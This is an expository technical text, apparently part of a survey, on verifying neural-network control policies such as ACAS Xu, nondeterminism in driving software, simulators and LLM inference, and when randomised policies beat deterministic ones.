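A property of this kind concerns one decision, whereas a collision results from a sequence of decisions and movements. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) examined whole flights, assuming perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows advisories instantly and an intruder that flies straight. Bak and Tran started from every possible near-collision and worked backwards, one second at a time, to see whether the networks could have led an aircraft there from outside the system's range. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded each state to a grid before passing it to the network, then checked each collision they found on the original system without rounding.

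They usually found a collision in less than a minute. In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the path of an intruder behind it, and the system turned it back into that path. The properties that Katz and colleagues had proved were still true, but they weren't enough to ensure safe flight.

Some of these cases would have been hard to find with random testing. In batches of 1.5 million random simulations, Bak and Tran found an average of 17 collisions per batch between aircraft at the same altitude. When the altitude difference was changing, the average was 0.07, or one collision in about 21 million runs. Directed searches are an alternative. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) describes one, a stress-testing method by Lee and colleagues that looks for encounters in which ACAS X has a near-collision and its predecessor, TCAS,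 does not.

Bak and Tran also proved that, under their assumptions, the rounded system never has a near-collision when the aircraft's own speed is restricted to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. It applies to a system that rounds its inputs in flight as well. Such a system behaves like a large lookup table, so the size of the network inside it hardly matters to the method. The number of inputs matters more, because each additional input greatly increases the number of grid points.

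### The table as a decision diagram

Verifying a compressed policy also raises the question of how closely it matches the original. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compared five of the 45 networks with the tables. The networks matched the tables in 92 to 99 per cent of states where the table entry was "clear of conflict", but in only 57 to 70 per cent of states where it was a turn. Julian and colleagues' 2 per cent error came from a different, larger network, but it was also an average over all states, which can hide errors in the smaller regions where the aircraft has to turn.

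Boniol and colleagues avoided the approximation by converting each table into a binary decision diagram, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions about the state, with identical branches merged. There is one table for each previous advisory, and each shrank from 944 megabytes to less than 3 without changing any advisories. To check a property, a computer collects the states that meet the property's conditions and looks for any with a forbidden advisory. If there are none, the property holds for the whole table.

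This settled some questions that Reluplex had left open. The property about strong turns, on which Reluplex timed out, holds in the corresponding table. So does the "weak left" property, so the network introduced that fault. But the strong-turn property fails in two of the other tables, and so does the property that the system advises "strong right" when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. Katz and colleagues had tested each of these on only one network, for a previous advisory of "clear of conflict", so the new failures don't contradict their results. The failures could mean that the tables are wrong or that the properties were too broad. Boniol and colleagues raise this question but don't answer it, and no verifier can, because someone must first specify the right behaviour.

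The diagrams also show that a policy can be easy to verify but impossible to read, since they come to about 1.5 million lines of code when written as a program. They store only the winning advisory, not the scores, so they can't yet handle several intruders at once.

Driving networks are harder to verify when their inputs are images. Each ACAS Xu network has five numerical inputs, so "an intruder straight ahead" is a range of angles. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends Reluplex to convolutional networks, the type most often used for images, but nobody can write "there is a lorry behind" as a range of brightness for each pixel. Properties of image networks therefore tend to concern small changes to a particular image. Proving them is useful but doesn't show that the car will recognise the next lorry. Properties are much easier to state for a separate planning stage that receives distances and speeds,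 like the merging policy, though any proof then depends on those measurements being accurate.

### When the policy draws at random

A neural network that represents a stochastic policy is a fixed function, because the same state always gives the same probabilities. A verifier can therefore bound those probabilities over a region of states, much as it bounds a score. However, such a network usually turns its outputs into probabilities with the softmax formula, which gives every action a probability above zero. The property "The car never merges into a gap of less than 22 metres" is then false, unless another component blocks the action. A verifier may still be able to prove that the probability of a failure is below some limit.

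Let Fₖ(s) be the probability of reaching a failure within k steps of state s. It is 1 if s is already a failure, and 0 if s is safe and no steps are left. Otherwise,

Fₖ(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Fₖ₋₁(sₐ),

where sₐ is the state that follows action a. Small risks accumulate in this sum. If a car has a 2.5 per cent chance of an unsafe merge at each of ten steps, its chance of making one is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22 per cent.

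Nobody can evaluate the formula separately for infinitely many states, so Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, group similar states. For each group, they calculate the lowest and highest probability that the policy gives to each action. The result is an interval MDP, in which each transition has a range of probabilities. Its worst-case probability of failure is an upper limit on the true probability.

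Suppose the probability of merging rises steadily from 1 per cent at a 20-metre gap to 4 per cent at a 24-metre gap, and that merging causes a collision only below 22 metres. If all these gaps are in one group, the analysis has to combine the worst outcome of merging, a collision, with the highest probability of merging, 4 per cent, so the limit on the collision probability is 4 per cent. If the group is split at 22 metres, the limit falls to 2.5 per cent, which is correct. Bacci and Parker's algorithm splits groups automatically where the policy's probabilities vary most. Smaller groups give tighter limits but make the analysis slower.

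One of their three test problems was a simple cruise control, in which a car starts 3 to 10 metres behind another and speeds up or slows down at each step. Over seven steps, the upper limit on the probability of passing the car in front ranged from 62 per cent, after 29 minutes of computing, to 3.1 per cent, after 152 minutes. The difference came from the analysis settings, so even 3.1 per cent may be far above the true risk. They also proved that a policy for keeping a bouncing ball in play had zero probability of failing over 20 steps, which took one or two minutes for a small range of starting states and 33 minutes for a larger one. The analysis of a pole-balancing policy took about 70 minutes to cover six steps and gave an upper limit of 5.7 per cent on the probability of failure.

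A proven limit of 3.1 per cent on the probability of failure would be far too high to certify a car. About 30,000 test runs without a failure would support a limit of 1 in 10,000, which is over 300 times lower. But the limit from testing would hold with 95 per cent confidence and as an average over the starting states sampled, whereas the proof covers every starting state, including rare ones.

It is hard to say how much of this computation is due to randomness. Bacci and Parker's networks had 64 or 128 ReLUs, fewer than half as many as the ACAS Xu networks, but their analysis followed sequences of decisions on a desktop computer, while Katz and colleagues checked one decision at a time. A stochastic policy should take more computation to verify, because the verifier has to solve two optimisation problems per action in each group, one for the lowest probability and one for the highest, and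 then follow every action the policy might draw. With a deterministic policy, it follows only the actions the policy takes somewhere in the group, and often there is just one.

*Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) verifies a policy with its actual probabilities, whereas earlier work it describes verifies only the most probable action. For the merging car, the earlier method would analyse a car that always merges at 30 metres and ignore the 30 per cent of occasions on which the real one waits. NASA's tool for writing formal requirements had a similar gap. Brat's slides *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance*, from about 2021, note that the tool could express what must always or eventually happen, but would need an extension to express probabilities.

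### A certificate for a random world

Deterministic policies need probabilistic proofs too, because they operate among drivers and sensors that vary at random. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, provide one for fixed policies subject to random disturbances. They want to show that the system reaches a target, such as the main carriageway, without first entering an unsafe state, with probability at least p. Their method trains a second neural network to serve as a certificate. It assigns a number V to each state, and a verifier then checks four conditions:

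- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 in every starting state.
- V is at least 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state.
- Outside the target, wherever V is no more than 1/(1 − p), it falls on average by at least some fixed amount at each step.

For p = 0.99, V must be at least 100 in every unsafe state. The reasoning is the same as for a gambler who starts with £1, can't go into debt and never gets favourable odds. The chance that the gambler ever has £100 is at most 1 in 100. Likewise, the car's chance of reaching an unsafe state before the target is at most 1 in 100. Because V keeps falling on average, the car must eventually reach one or the other. Unlike Bacci and Parker's limits, this guarantee has no maximum number of steps.

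The fourth condition averages over the random disturbances. In principle, the average could also include the policy's own random number z as another disturbance, and the same argument would then cover a stochastic policy. But when the policy draws between separate actions such as "merge" and "wait", the next state jumps as z crosses 0.7, and Žikelić and colleagues' method assumes that the system has no such jumps.

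## Does the running vehicle repeat itself?

A verifier treats the policy as a mathematical function, but the car runs a program that computes this function on several processors at once, from sensor data whose arrival times vary. A car with the deterministic policy μ can therefore meet the same traffic twice and merge only once, even though its code draws no random numbers. This happens when the arithmetic comes out differently or μ receives a different input.

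### The order of a sum

Computers store most numbers to a limited number of significant digits and round after each operation. Suppose a processor keeps three digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with the 1,000, adding the first 4 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives the same result. If it adds the two 4s first and then the 1,000, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A network that triggers a merge when this sum exceeds 1,005 would do so only if the processor added the 4s first. The common 32-bit format keeps about seven digits, so real differences are much smaller, but they can still change which action is chosen when two have nearly equal scores.

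Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021) point out in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* that a program makes the same rounding errors every time it runs on the same hardware, provided it adds numbers in the same order. Parallel hardware can change the order. A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum among many cores, and if each core adds its share to the total as soon as it finishes, the order depends on which cores finish first.

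Repeated runs of the same computation give different results less often than many engineers assume, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. Its example program multiplies the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, and the results are identical to the last bit. Most neural-network software combines partial sums in a fixed order, with little loss of speed.

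### Threads, messages and dropped frames

Timing causes more trouble than arithmetic. Driving software consists of many components that run at once and exchange messages, and the operating system decides when each thread, or sequence of instructions, runs. *Achieving Determinism in Adaptive AUTOSAR* (Menard, Goens and colleagues, 2019) studies the car industry's software standard for computationally demanding functions. In its smallest example, a program sets a value on a server, adds to it and reads it back. The program should print 3, but the server handles each request in a separate thread, so the requests can take effect in any order and the program prints one of four results.

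The AUTOSAR Adaptive Platform standard has three sources of nondeterministic behaviour: threads within a component, the order in which a component processes messages from different senders, and unpredictable message delays. AUTOSAR's remedy, the "deterministic client", controls the tasks inside one component but not the messages between components. *An Investigation of the AUTOSAR Adaptive Platform from an Industry Perspective* (2026) also says it solves only the thread problem.

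Menard and colleagues then measured a brake assistant that the AUTOSAR consortium supplies as a demonstration. It has five components in a chain. A camera component sends a frame about every 50 milliseconds, and later components find the lane, detect vehicles in it and decide whether to brake. Each component runs every 50 milliseconds and reads a buffer that holds only the latest item.

If a component reads its buffer at 50, 100 and 150 milliseconds, and frames arrive at 49, 101 and 149, it reads the first frame at 50 and finds nothing new at 100. By 150, the third frame has overwritten the second, so a delay of a few milliseconds has made the component miss a frame. The vehicle detector receives the lane and the image separately, so it can also combine the lane from one frame with the image from another.

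In 20 experiments of 100,000 frames each, a brake assistant dropped or mismatched between 0.018 and 22.25 per cent of its inputs, with an average of 5.6 per cent. The share seemed to depend mainly on exactly when its components had started. An engineer who tested it after a good start could conclude that it was nearly faultless, then get a thousand times as many errors after the next restart.

Time limits can have a similar effect. Suppose a planner compares possible paths for 50 milliseconds and then takes the best one it has found. On a busy processor, it may compare 80 paths instead of 100 and miss the one it chose last time. Engineers can prevent this by fixing the number of paths instead of the time, but they must then allow enough time for the slowest case.

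### The price of a fixed order

Menard and colleagues' remedy for the brake assistant is logical time. Each message carries a tag, and components process messages in the order of their tags, whatever order they arrive in. A component that receives a message with tag t waits until

t + D + L + E

before using it, where D is the sender's time limit, L is the longest time a message can take and E is the largest possible difference between the computers' clocks. By then, no message with an earlier tag can still be on its way. The vehicle detector acts only when it has a lane and an image with the same tag.

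The rebuilt brake assistant ran correctly, but it always had to allow for the slowest case. The four components after the camera had time limits of 5, 25, 25 and 5 milliseconds, and each of the three messages between them was allowed another 5. A brake signal can therefore come 75 milliseconds after the frame, and a car at 30 metres per second travels about 2.3 metres in that time. The original wasn't necessarily faster, because a frame could wait up to 50 milliseconds at each component. Engineers can set shorter limits if they accept occasional errors, and the software detects each error instead of silently losing a frame.

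A cruder remedy is to run everything on one processor core. Chance and colleagues describe a debugging program called rr that does this, so that no two threads can change the same data at once. This sacrifices the speed of parallel processing, which a car with several cameras can hardly do without. Zhao and colleagues keep parallel processing in their robot framework but require each module to declare when it runs, and each connection to declare which messages the receiver will use. A slow planner and a controller that runs 200 times a second can then work together in a repeatable order.

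The computer scientist Edward Lee argues in *Determinism* (2021) that determinism is a property of models, not of physical systems, and that whether a model is deterministic depends on what it counts as an input. In the rebuilt brake assistant, for example, the software tags each camera frame with its arrival time, and the model counts that time as an input. Given the same frames and times, the model allows only one result, but two real drives will never have exactly the same times. The hardware can also depart from the model. Radiation occasionally flips a bit in memory, for instance, which is why large computing centres use memory that corrects such errors. Calling a vehicle deterministic therefore means that a model of it is deterministic and that the hardware nearly always behaves as the model assumes.

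### Simulators that change their verdict

Engineers look for many driving faults in simulation. Testing μ with a single run of each scenario works only if the simulator gives the same result on every run. Many simulators use video-game engines, whose designers care more about speed than repeatability. Chance and colleagues tested CARLA, a popular open-source driving simulator, by running six scenes at a T-junction 1,000 times each. The cars and pedestrians followed fixed routes, so no driving policy could cause variation.

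The researchers wanted positions to vary by no more than 1 centimetre. The standard deviation of a vehicle's position reached 59 centimetres when a car hit a pedestrian. In scenes with only pedestrians, the standard deviation of their positions stayed below a billionth of a millimetre. The variation grew when other programs kept the processors busy, and it jumped after collisions. In one scene, a car that had not been in the collision began to deviate about five seconds later. When the researchers kept the processor load to 75 per cent or less and discarded all data from after a collision, the largest deviation was 0.98 centimetres.

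Rare deviations are easy to miss. In an early trial, 997 of 1,000 runs agreed almost perfectly, and three deviated by about 10 centimetres or more. At that rate, an engineer who made only 100 runs would have a 74 per cent chance of seeing no such deviation.

Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, examined whether such variation changes test results. They ran each randomly generated test ten times, fixing the random seeds wherever the simulator allowed it. In most setups they checked four requirements: staying in lane, keeping a distance from vehicles, keeping a distance from fixed objects, and reaching the destination. The table's last column gives the result for whichever requirement was least consistent.

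| Driving software | Simulator | Tests | Tests with both passes and failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA's built-in autopilot | CARLA | 1,000 | 16% |
| Pylot, built from separate modules | CARLA | 1,000 | 6% |
| Transfuser, a single neural network | CARLA | 100 | 40% |
| BeamNG's built-in autopilot, in a town with traffic | BeamNG | 1,000 | 74% |
| BeamNG's built-in autopilot, alone on a one-lane road | BeamNG | 1,000 | 1% |

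The neural networks in Pylot and Transfuser gave the same output whenever they received the same input, so Amini and colleagues suspect that the differences between runs come from the simulators and their timing, though they did not isolate the causes. For example, both simulators add random noise to camera images, and an image may reach the driving software at a slightly different time in each run.

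Discarding inconsistent tests would be a mistake. Two of the researchers watched recordings of 40 such tests, and only one recording showed something physically impossible. Most of the others showed drives that a real car might make. Running each Pylot test once revealed 19 cases in which the car came too close to another vehicle, while running each ten times revealed 66.

Later work with newer driving software found similar results. In *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran TransFuser++, a successor to Transfuser, with frozen parameters ten times through each of 128 CARLA scenarios. The number of violations changed between runs in 40 scenarios. They also tested a different network on 200 scenarios in MetaDrive, a lighter simulator, and every vehicle followed exactly the same path each time. Repeatable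 simulation is therefore possible, though the MetaDrive scenarios had no pedestrians or cyclists. They used an old version of CARLA, and its developers say that later versions repeat better. However, *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) still lists physics calculations, image rendering and parallel execution as causes of unrepeatable results in common simulators.

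One response is to test in two simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes a search for scenarios that lead to failures in both, on the reasoning that such failures are less likely to be artifacts of one simulator. Using two simulators roughly doubles the computing, and the search may miss real faults that only one of them reproduces.

### Replaying the planner alone

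*DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the variation in two leading open-source driving systems, Apollo and Autoware, to the timing of messages between modules. In both systems, the planner gives identical output for identical input, but it starts each calculation with the latest message from each of the other modules, so its input can differ between runs.

The driving software Apollo can behave differently when the same simulated scene is repeated. In one scene, it has to pass a stationary car while another car waits at a red light. In 16 of 20 runs, Apollo stopped well behind the waiting car. In the other four, it pulled up beside the waiting car, turned left from a straight-only lane, and hit it. Across 6,158 scenarios from eight test generators, Huai and colleagues found 187 in which a collision happened in some runs but not others.

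DeFT uses recordings of the messages that Apollo's modules exchange. Apollo can make these recordings without slowing the planner, but they show only when each message appeared, not which messages the planner had read when it made a decision. DeFT therefore tries different combinations of messages until the planner, running alone, reproduces its original path. It reproduced all 658 collision failures found in the full simulations and cut the time needed to reproduce a failure by 44 to 78 per cent.

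Replaying recorded messages gives engineers the exact repetition they need for explanations, without requiring the whole vehicle to be repeatable. It is less useful for testing a repair. If the repaired planner chose a different path, the car would soon be somewhere else, and the remaining messages would no longer match what its sensors would have measured. Engineers then need a simulator again, with its variation between runs.

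### Temperature zero

Some driving systems generate their plans with models like those that write text. The model produces a sequence of tokens, which may be words or coded positions along a path, and it gives every possible next token a score z. The software turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula

P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where T is the temperature. Suppose the next token is either "merge" or "wait", with scores of 0.85 and 0. At T = 1, the probability of "merge" is 0.7. At T = 0.5 it rises to about 0.85, and as T approaches zero it approaches 1. At "temperature zero", the software simply takes the token with the highest score, so the policy is deterministic on paper.

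At higher temperatures, fixing the seed repeats the random numbers but not necessarily the probabilities. If a change in rounding lowers the probability of "merge" from 0.7 to 0.6999, a random number of 0.69995 no longer produces a merge. If two threads share a generator, which thread gets which number also depends on their timing. Seeds also matter for diffusion models, which generate a path by refining random noise step by step. The starting noise helps determine the path, so engineers have to record it or its seed.

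Thinking Machines Lab tested whether a language model gives identical output at temperature zero. It asked Qwen3-235B, an openly available model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Each new token depends on all the earlier ones, so a single difference can change the rest of the answer.

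The outputs varied because the server processes requests in batches, and the number of requests in a batch affects how its GPU routines, called kernels, divide up their sums. Dividing a sum differently changes the rounding slightly, and this can decide which token is chosen when two have almost the same score. The server produces identical outputs if it receives the same set of requests, but each user sees only their own, so the others act like a hidden random input.

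Thinking Machines Lab wrote kernels that add numbers in the same order for any batch size, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests. The repeatable version took 55 seconds, or 42 after the researchers improved one kernel, about 60 per cent longer than the standard software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, adopted these methods.

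A car that runs its model on board doesn't share it with other users, so its batch size may well be constant. Inconsistent decisions are more likely to appear after a crash, when investigators replay the scene on other computers. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a language model's answers can change with the batch size, the number of GPUs and the GPU version. An investigator who runs hundreds of recorded scenes at once on a data-centre GPU could therefore get a different decision from the one the car made, even at temperature zero. Replaying the scenes on a copy of the car's computer would avoid this, as would recording the model's output.

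### Two scenes that look the same

A car with a fixed threshold can appear inconsistent even if it always responds the same way to the same measurement. With a threshold of 28 metres, it waits when it measures a gap of 27.99 metres and merges at 28.01, though the two gaps look identical to a passenger. Better engineering can move this threshold but not remove it. A gap can be any length, but the car must either merge or wait, so any fixed rule for waiting at small gaps and merging at large ones must switch abruptly at some length.

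A stochastic policy can avoid the jump by changing its probabilities gradually, perhaps from a 50 per cent chance of merging at a gap of 27.99 metres to 51 per cent at 28.01. The passenger would not benefit, because with a fresh draw each time the car would act differently at the two gaps about half the time. A deterministic car does so only when its boundary lies between them.

Traffic can then magnify a small difference. If a 1-millimetre difference in a car's position doubled every second, it would exceed 1 metre after ten seconds. Osikowicz and colleagues observed a similar effect when a car driven by TransFuser++ met a red car at a four-way junction. The vehicles' positions differed slightly between runs. In one run the TransFuser++ car crossed safely, and in another it hit the red car. In a third, neither car could move, and in a fourth, the same deadlock ended in several collisions,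 including one with a motorcyclist.

Engineers may not know where a learned network's boundaries are. Amini and colleagues suggest that Transfuser was less consistent than Pylot because a single network turns its images directly into driving commands, while Pylot's separate controller can correct small errors. The results support this only in part. For staying in lane, 40 per cent of Transfuser's tests gave inconsistent results, compared with about 1 per cent of Pylot's. For distance from other vehicles, Transfuser was slightly more consistent, with 4 per cent of its tests giving inconsistent results compared with 6 per cent of Pylot's.

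Engineers can reduce repeated switching by having the policy take its previous decision into account. The car might begin a merge only when the gap is above 29 metres and abandon it only when the gap falls below 27, much as ACAS Xu tends to keep its previous advisory. Small measurement errors would then rarely reverse a decision. But the car's response to a 28-metre gap would depend on whether it had already begun to merge, so explaining to a passenger why it waited may require describing the previous few seconds as well as the gap.

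## When does choosing at random perform better?

A stochastic policy is harder to explain and slower to verify than a deterministic one, which can often achieve the same expected return, so engineers need a good reason to use it. Apart from cases where an opponent adapts to a predictable car, randomness helps in two situations: when the policy lacks the observations or memory to tell different states apart, and when a limit applies to an average across trips rather than to each trip.

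### Where a fixed choice is enough

Every finite, fully observed MDP with discounted rewards has an optimal deterministic policy, because a weighted average can't exceed its largest term. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return if the car takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. If the car draws its action from π instead of choosing the best one, its expected return is

Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s, a) ≤ maxₐ Q(s, a).

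In the earlier merging example, at a collision risk of 1 per cent, merging had an expected return of 6.7 and waiting had 6. A car that merges with probability 0.7 has an expected return of 0.7 × 6.7 + 0.3 × 6 = 6.49, which is 0.21 less than a car that always merges. If the two actions had equal expected returns, choosing between them at random would make no difference to the car's expected return.

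The same argument applies in every state. What happens next depends only on the present state and action, so choosing the best action in one state never lowers the return from another. A policy that takes the best action everywhere therefore does at least as well as any stochastic policy, even one that uses the whole history. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994) point out in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* that a learning system can restrict its search to deterministic policies in such problems.

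Designers of safety-critical systems may care more about the probability of staying safe than about the expected return. Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023), in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems*, prove that deterministic policies are sufficient for this goal too. Let Vₖ(s) be the lowest value that any policy can achieve for Fₖ(s), the probability of a failure within k steps. The calculation is the same as for Fₖ(s), except that it takes the safest action at each step instead of averaging over the policy's draws:

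Vₖ(s) = minₐ Σ p(s′|s, a) Vₖ₋₁(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. Drawing between actions would give a weighted average of their risks, which can't be lower than the smallest of them. The safest action can depend on how many steps are left, so the policy may need a clock. The theorem covers continuous positions and speeds, provided that the range of actions is closed and bounded and that small changes in the state or action change the transition probabilities only slightly.

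### Two bays that look alike

Both theorems assume that the policy receives the full state. Singh and colleagues constructed a very small example in which it doesn't. In a vehicle version of it, a shuttle carries goods between two bays that look identical to its camera. It has to turn left out of one bay and right out of the other. A correct turn earns R and takes the shuttle to the other bay, while a wrong turn earns −R and leaves it where it is.

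A deterministic memoryless policy has to make the same turn at both bays. If the shuttle always turns left, it earns R at most once, then gets stuck at the bay where it should turn right and loses R at every step. If it flips a fair coin, it makes the correct turn half the time and averages 0. If it turns left with some other probability p, its long-run average is −(2p − 1)²R per step, because it spends most of its time at the bay where it usually makes the wrong turn. A fair coin is therefore the best memoryless policy in the long run.

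The shuttle does much better if it alternates between left and right, which takes one bit of memory to record the last turn. It may lose R on its first turn, but it earns R on every turn after that. The table shows each policy's results, with the return calculated for R = 1 and γ = 0.9.

| Policy | Long-run average per step | Discounted return |
|---|---|---|
| Always make the same turn | −R | −8 at best |
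| Flip a fair coin | 0 | 0 |
| Alternate | R | 8 at worst |
| Know which bay it is | R | 10 |

Because R can be arbitrarily large, a deterministic memoryless policy can do worse than a coin flip by any amount, and a coin flip can do worse than a policy with one bit of memory by any amount. Painting a number on each bay would work even better than memory, because the shuttle would also get its first turn right.

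In more complicated problems, a policy can store a belief state, which is a probability for each state the system might be in. Suppose the merging car starts with a 50 per cent belief that the driver behind will yield. If yielding drivers slow down in 80 per cent of one-second intervals and other drivers do so in 20 per cent, then two seconds of slowing by the driver behind raise the belief to 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 94 per cent. The belief contains everything in the past that helps to predict the future, so engineers can treat it as the state of a fully observed MDP, in which a deterministic policy is again optimal. ACAS Xu does something similar when it averages over several estimates of the state.

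Singh and colleagues preferred memoryless stochastic policies because estimating the state takes a lot of data and computation and usually requires strong assumptions, such as knowing the number of states in advance. But *Learning Policies with External Memory* cites a proof by Littman that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard. It adds that memoryless policies often perform fairly well in practice.

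### An exit on the far left or the far right

A policy can also lack information when its sensors work perfectly, because its training didn't cover its current situation. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, treat this as another form of partial observation. The policy has full data on the present scene, but that data doesn't determine which of several possible environments it is in.

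One of their examples is a tree of left-right choices, which could represent a car park where a driverless car passes ten forks in a row. The exit is equally likely to be at the far left or the far right, and every other path leads back to the entrance. The car always knows which fork it has reached, but not where the exit is. It earns a reward of 1 for finding the exit.

A deterministic memoryless policy takes the same path every time. If the car always turns left, it gets out of half of such car parks and circles forever in the other half, so its expected return is at most one-half. The best memoryless policy flips a coin at the first fork only, then keeps turning in the direction the coin chose. It will eventually find the exit in either kind of car park, so its return is close to 1 when the discount factor is close to 1. With a discount factor of 0.99 per fork, the returns are 0.45 for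 the deterministic memoryless policy and 0.83 for the policy with one coin flip. A deterministic policy that remembers which side it tried last gets 0.86, because it doesn't repeat a wrong turn.

Randomness helps only at the first fork. A car that flips a coin at all ten forks has a return of about 0.01, since it reaches the exit on only one trip in 1,024. Ghosh and colleagues prove that in deep enough trees, any policy with a fixed minimum of randomness in every state does little better than this. Adding randomness to every decision is therefore a poor way to handle uncertainty about one of them.

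They also tested an agent that had to name the item of clothing in a photograph and could guess again whenever it was wrong. They trained it on 10,000 photographs with a standard method that assumes a fully observed MDP. On a new photograph, the agent either guessed correctly at once or repeated its wrong answer until time ran out. It did better on new photographs when it guessed at random after a mistake or worked through the remaining labels in order of probability.

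Suppose only two labels are possible, with probabilities of 64 and 36 per cent. An agent that always guesses the more likely label is right on its first guess in 64 per cent of cases and never right in the others. Ghosh and colleagues show that the best memoryless policy chooses labels in proportion to the square roots of their probabilities, which are 0.8 and 0.6 here. It guesses the more likely label about 57 per cent of the time and needs 1.96 guesses on average, slightly fewer than the 2 needed with a fair coin. An agent that remembers its first guess can try the more likely label first and then the other, which takes 1.36 guesses on average.

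Similarly, a car that stops for a plastic bag it has classified as a rock may stay there as long as the image and the policy remain the same. A random choice would eventually get it moving, but it would be safer for the car to track how long it has waited and then take another image from a slightly different angle.

Choosing at random can also beat a deterministic policy that was a bad choice. In another example from Ghosh and colleagues, a risky action is best in nearly all possible worlds but disastrous in the rest. Suppose it earns 1 in 99 per cent of worlds and loses 199 in the others, while a safe action always earns 0. Always taking the risky action has an expected value of −1 per step, and choosing between the two with a fair coin raises it to −0.5. But always taking the safe action gives 0, so the best policy is still deterministic.

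### A limit on average risk

Limits on risk can make randomness useful even when the policy has complete information. Suppose a delivery van can take a fast route, with a return of 10 and a risk of 2, or a slow route, with a return of 4 and no risk. The operator requires an average risk of no more than 1. If the van has to take the same route every day, it must take the slow one, for a return of 4. If a fair coin flip decides the route each day, the average return is 7 and the average risk is 1, which meets the limit.

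Alternating between the routes gives the same averages without any randomness, and the van only has to store which route it took the day before. An operator with many vans could also assign half of them permanently to the fast route. With any of these methods, half the trips still have a risk cost of 2. The extra return comes from applying the limit to the average, which lets safe trips compensate for risky ones. If the limit applied to every trip, no policy could use the fast route, and both kinds of policy would earn 4.

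*Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) introduces the problem using the example of a self-driving car that randomly changes lanes or runs out of fuel. A deterministic policy would prevent the random lane changes, but the car can still run out of fuel on every second trip if the fuel limit applies only to the average across trips.

Choosing between routes at random can also perform better under a chance constraint, which limits the probability of a bad trip. If the operator allows 5 per cent of trips to exceed a risk cost of 1, the van can take the fast route 5 per cent of the time and earn 4.3 on average.

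With better sensing, a deterministic policy can outperform the coin. Suppose the fast route's risk cost varies evenly between 1 and 3 from day to day, still averaging 2, and the van can measure it before setting off. The van can then take the fast route only when the risk cost is below about 2.24. This keeps the average risk cost at 1 but lets the van use the fast route on 62 per cent of days, which raises the average return to 7.7. The operator can also explain the reason for each decision to a customer.

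Deterministic policies can always match stochastic ones when the state itself varies enough at random. Feinberg and Piunovskiy (2018), in *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs*, consider problems in which no single state has a positive probability, either at the start or after any action, as when continuous noise affects every step. They prove that for every policy there is a deterministic one with exactly the same expected rewards and costs, however many of these there are. In a finite problem, deterministic policies that depend only on the state give a finite set of combinations of return and cost, such as a return of 4 at cost 0 or 10 at cost 2, and only choosing at random can reach the points in between.

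The theorem does not guarantee a sensible policy. For example, the van could take the fast route whenever its clock shows fewer than 500 milliseconds past the second at departure. This policy is deterministic if the clock is part of the state, and it works as well as flipping a fair coin. But it is no easier to justify than the coin flip, because the milliseconds have nothing to do with either route.

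### Why the best deterministic plan is hard to find

Under a limit on average cost, engineers can compute an optimal stochastic policy efficiently with linear programming, but finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard, as Feinberg proved in 2000. The deterministic problem resembles the knapsack problem, which involves choosing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit.

Suppose a journey has three legs, each with a slow road and a fast road, and the total risk cost may not exceed 4.

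| Leg | Extra return from the fast road | Risk cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 |
| B | 5 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 2 |

If the limit applies to the average, a stochastic policy can start with the leg that gives the most return per unit of risk. It takes the fast road on A and flips a fair coin to choose the road on B, for an average extra return of 11.5 at an average risk of 4. A deterministic plan can't take the fast road on B half the time, so its best choice is the fast road on B and C, for an extra return of 10, even though A gives the most return per unit of risk. The best choice on one leg therefore depends on the choices on all the others, and with 30 legs there are over a billion possible plans.

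McMahan's algorithm finds a deterministic policy that is nearly optimal. It works in three steps:

1. **Reverse the problem.** Instead of looking for the highest return within a cost limit, look for the lowest cost at which a policy can achieve a given return.
2. **Give each state a demand.** The demand is the return that the policy still has to collect. When the policy chooses an action, it also sets a demand for each state that might follow. If the demand is now 6 and the next action earns 1, the demands for the next states must average at least 5. The policy could ask for 8 if the road ahead is clear and 2 if it is congested, provided that these are equally likely.
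3. **Round the demands.** Setting the demands is itself a kind of knapsack problem. The algorithm therefore deals with the possible next states one at a time and rounds the running total, so that it has far fewer combinations to consider.

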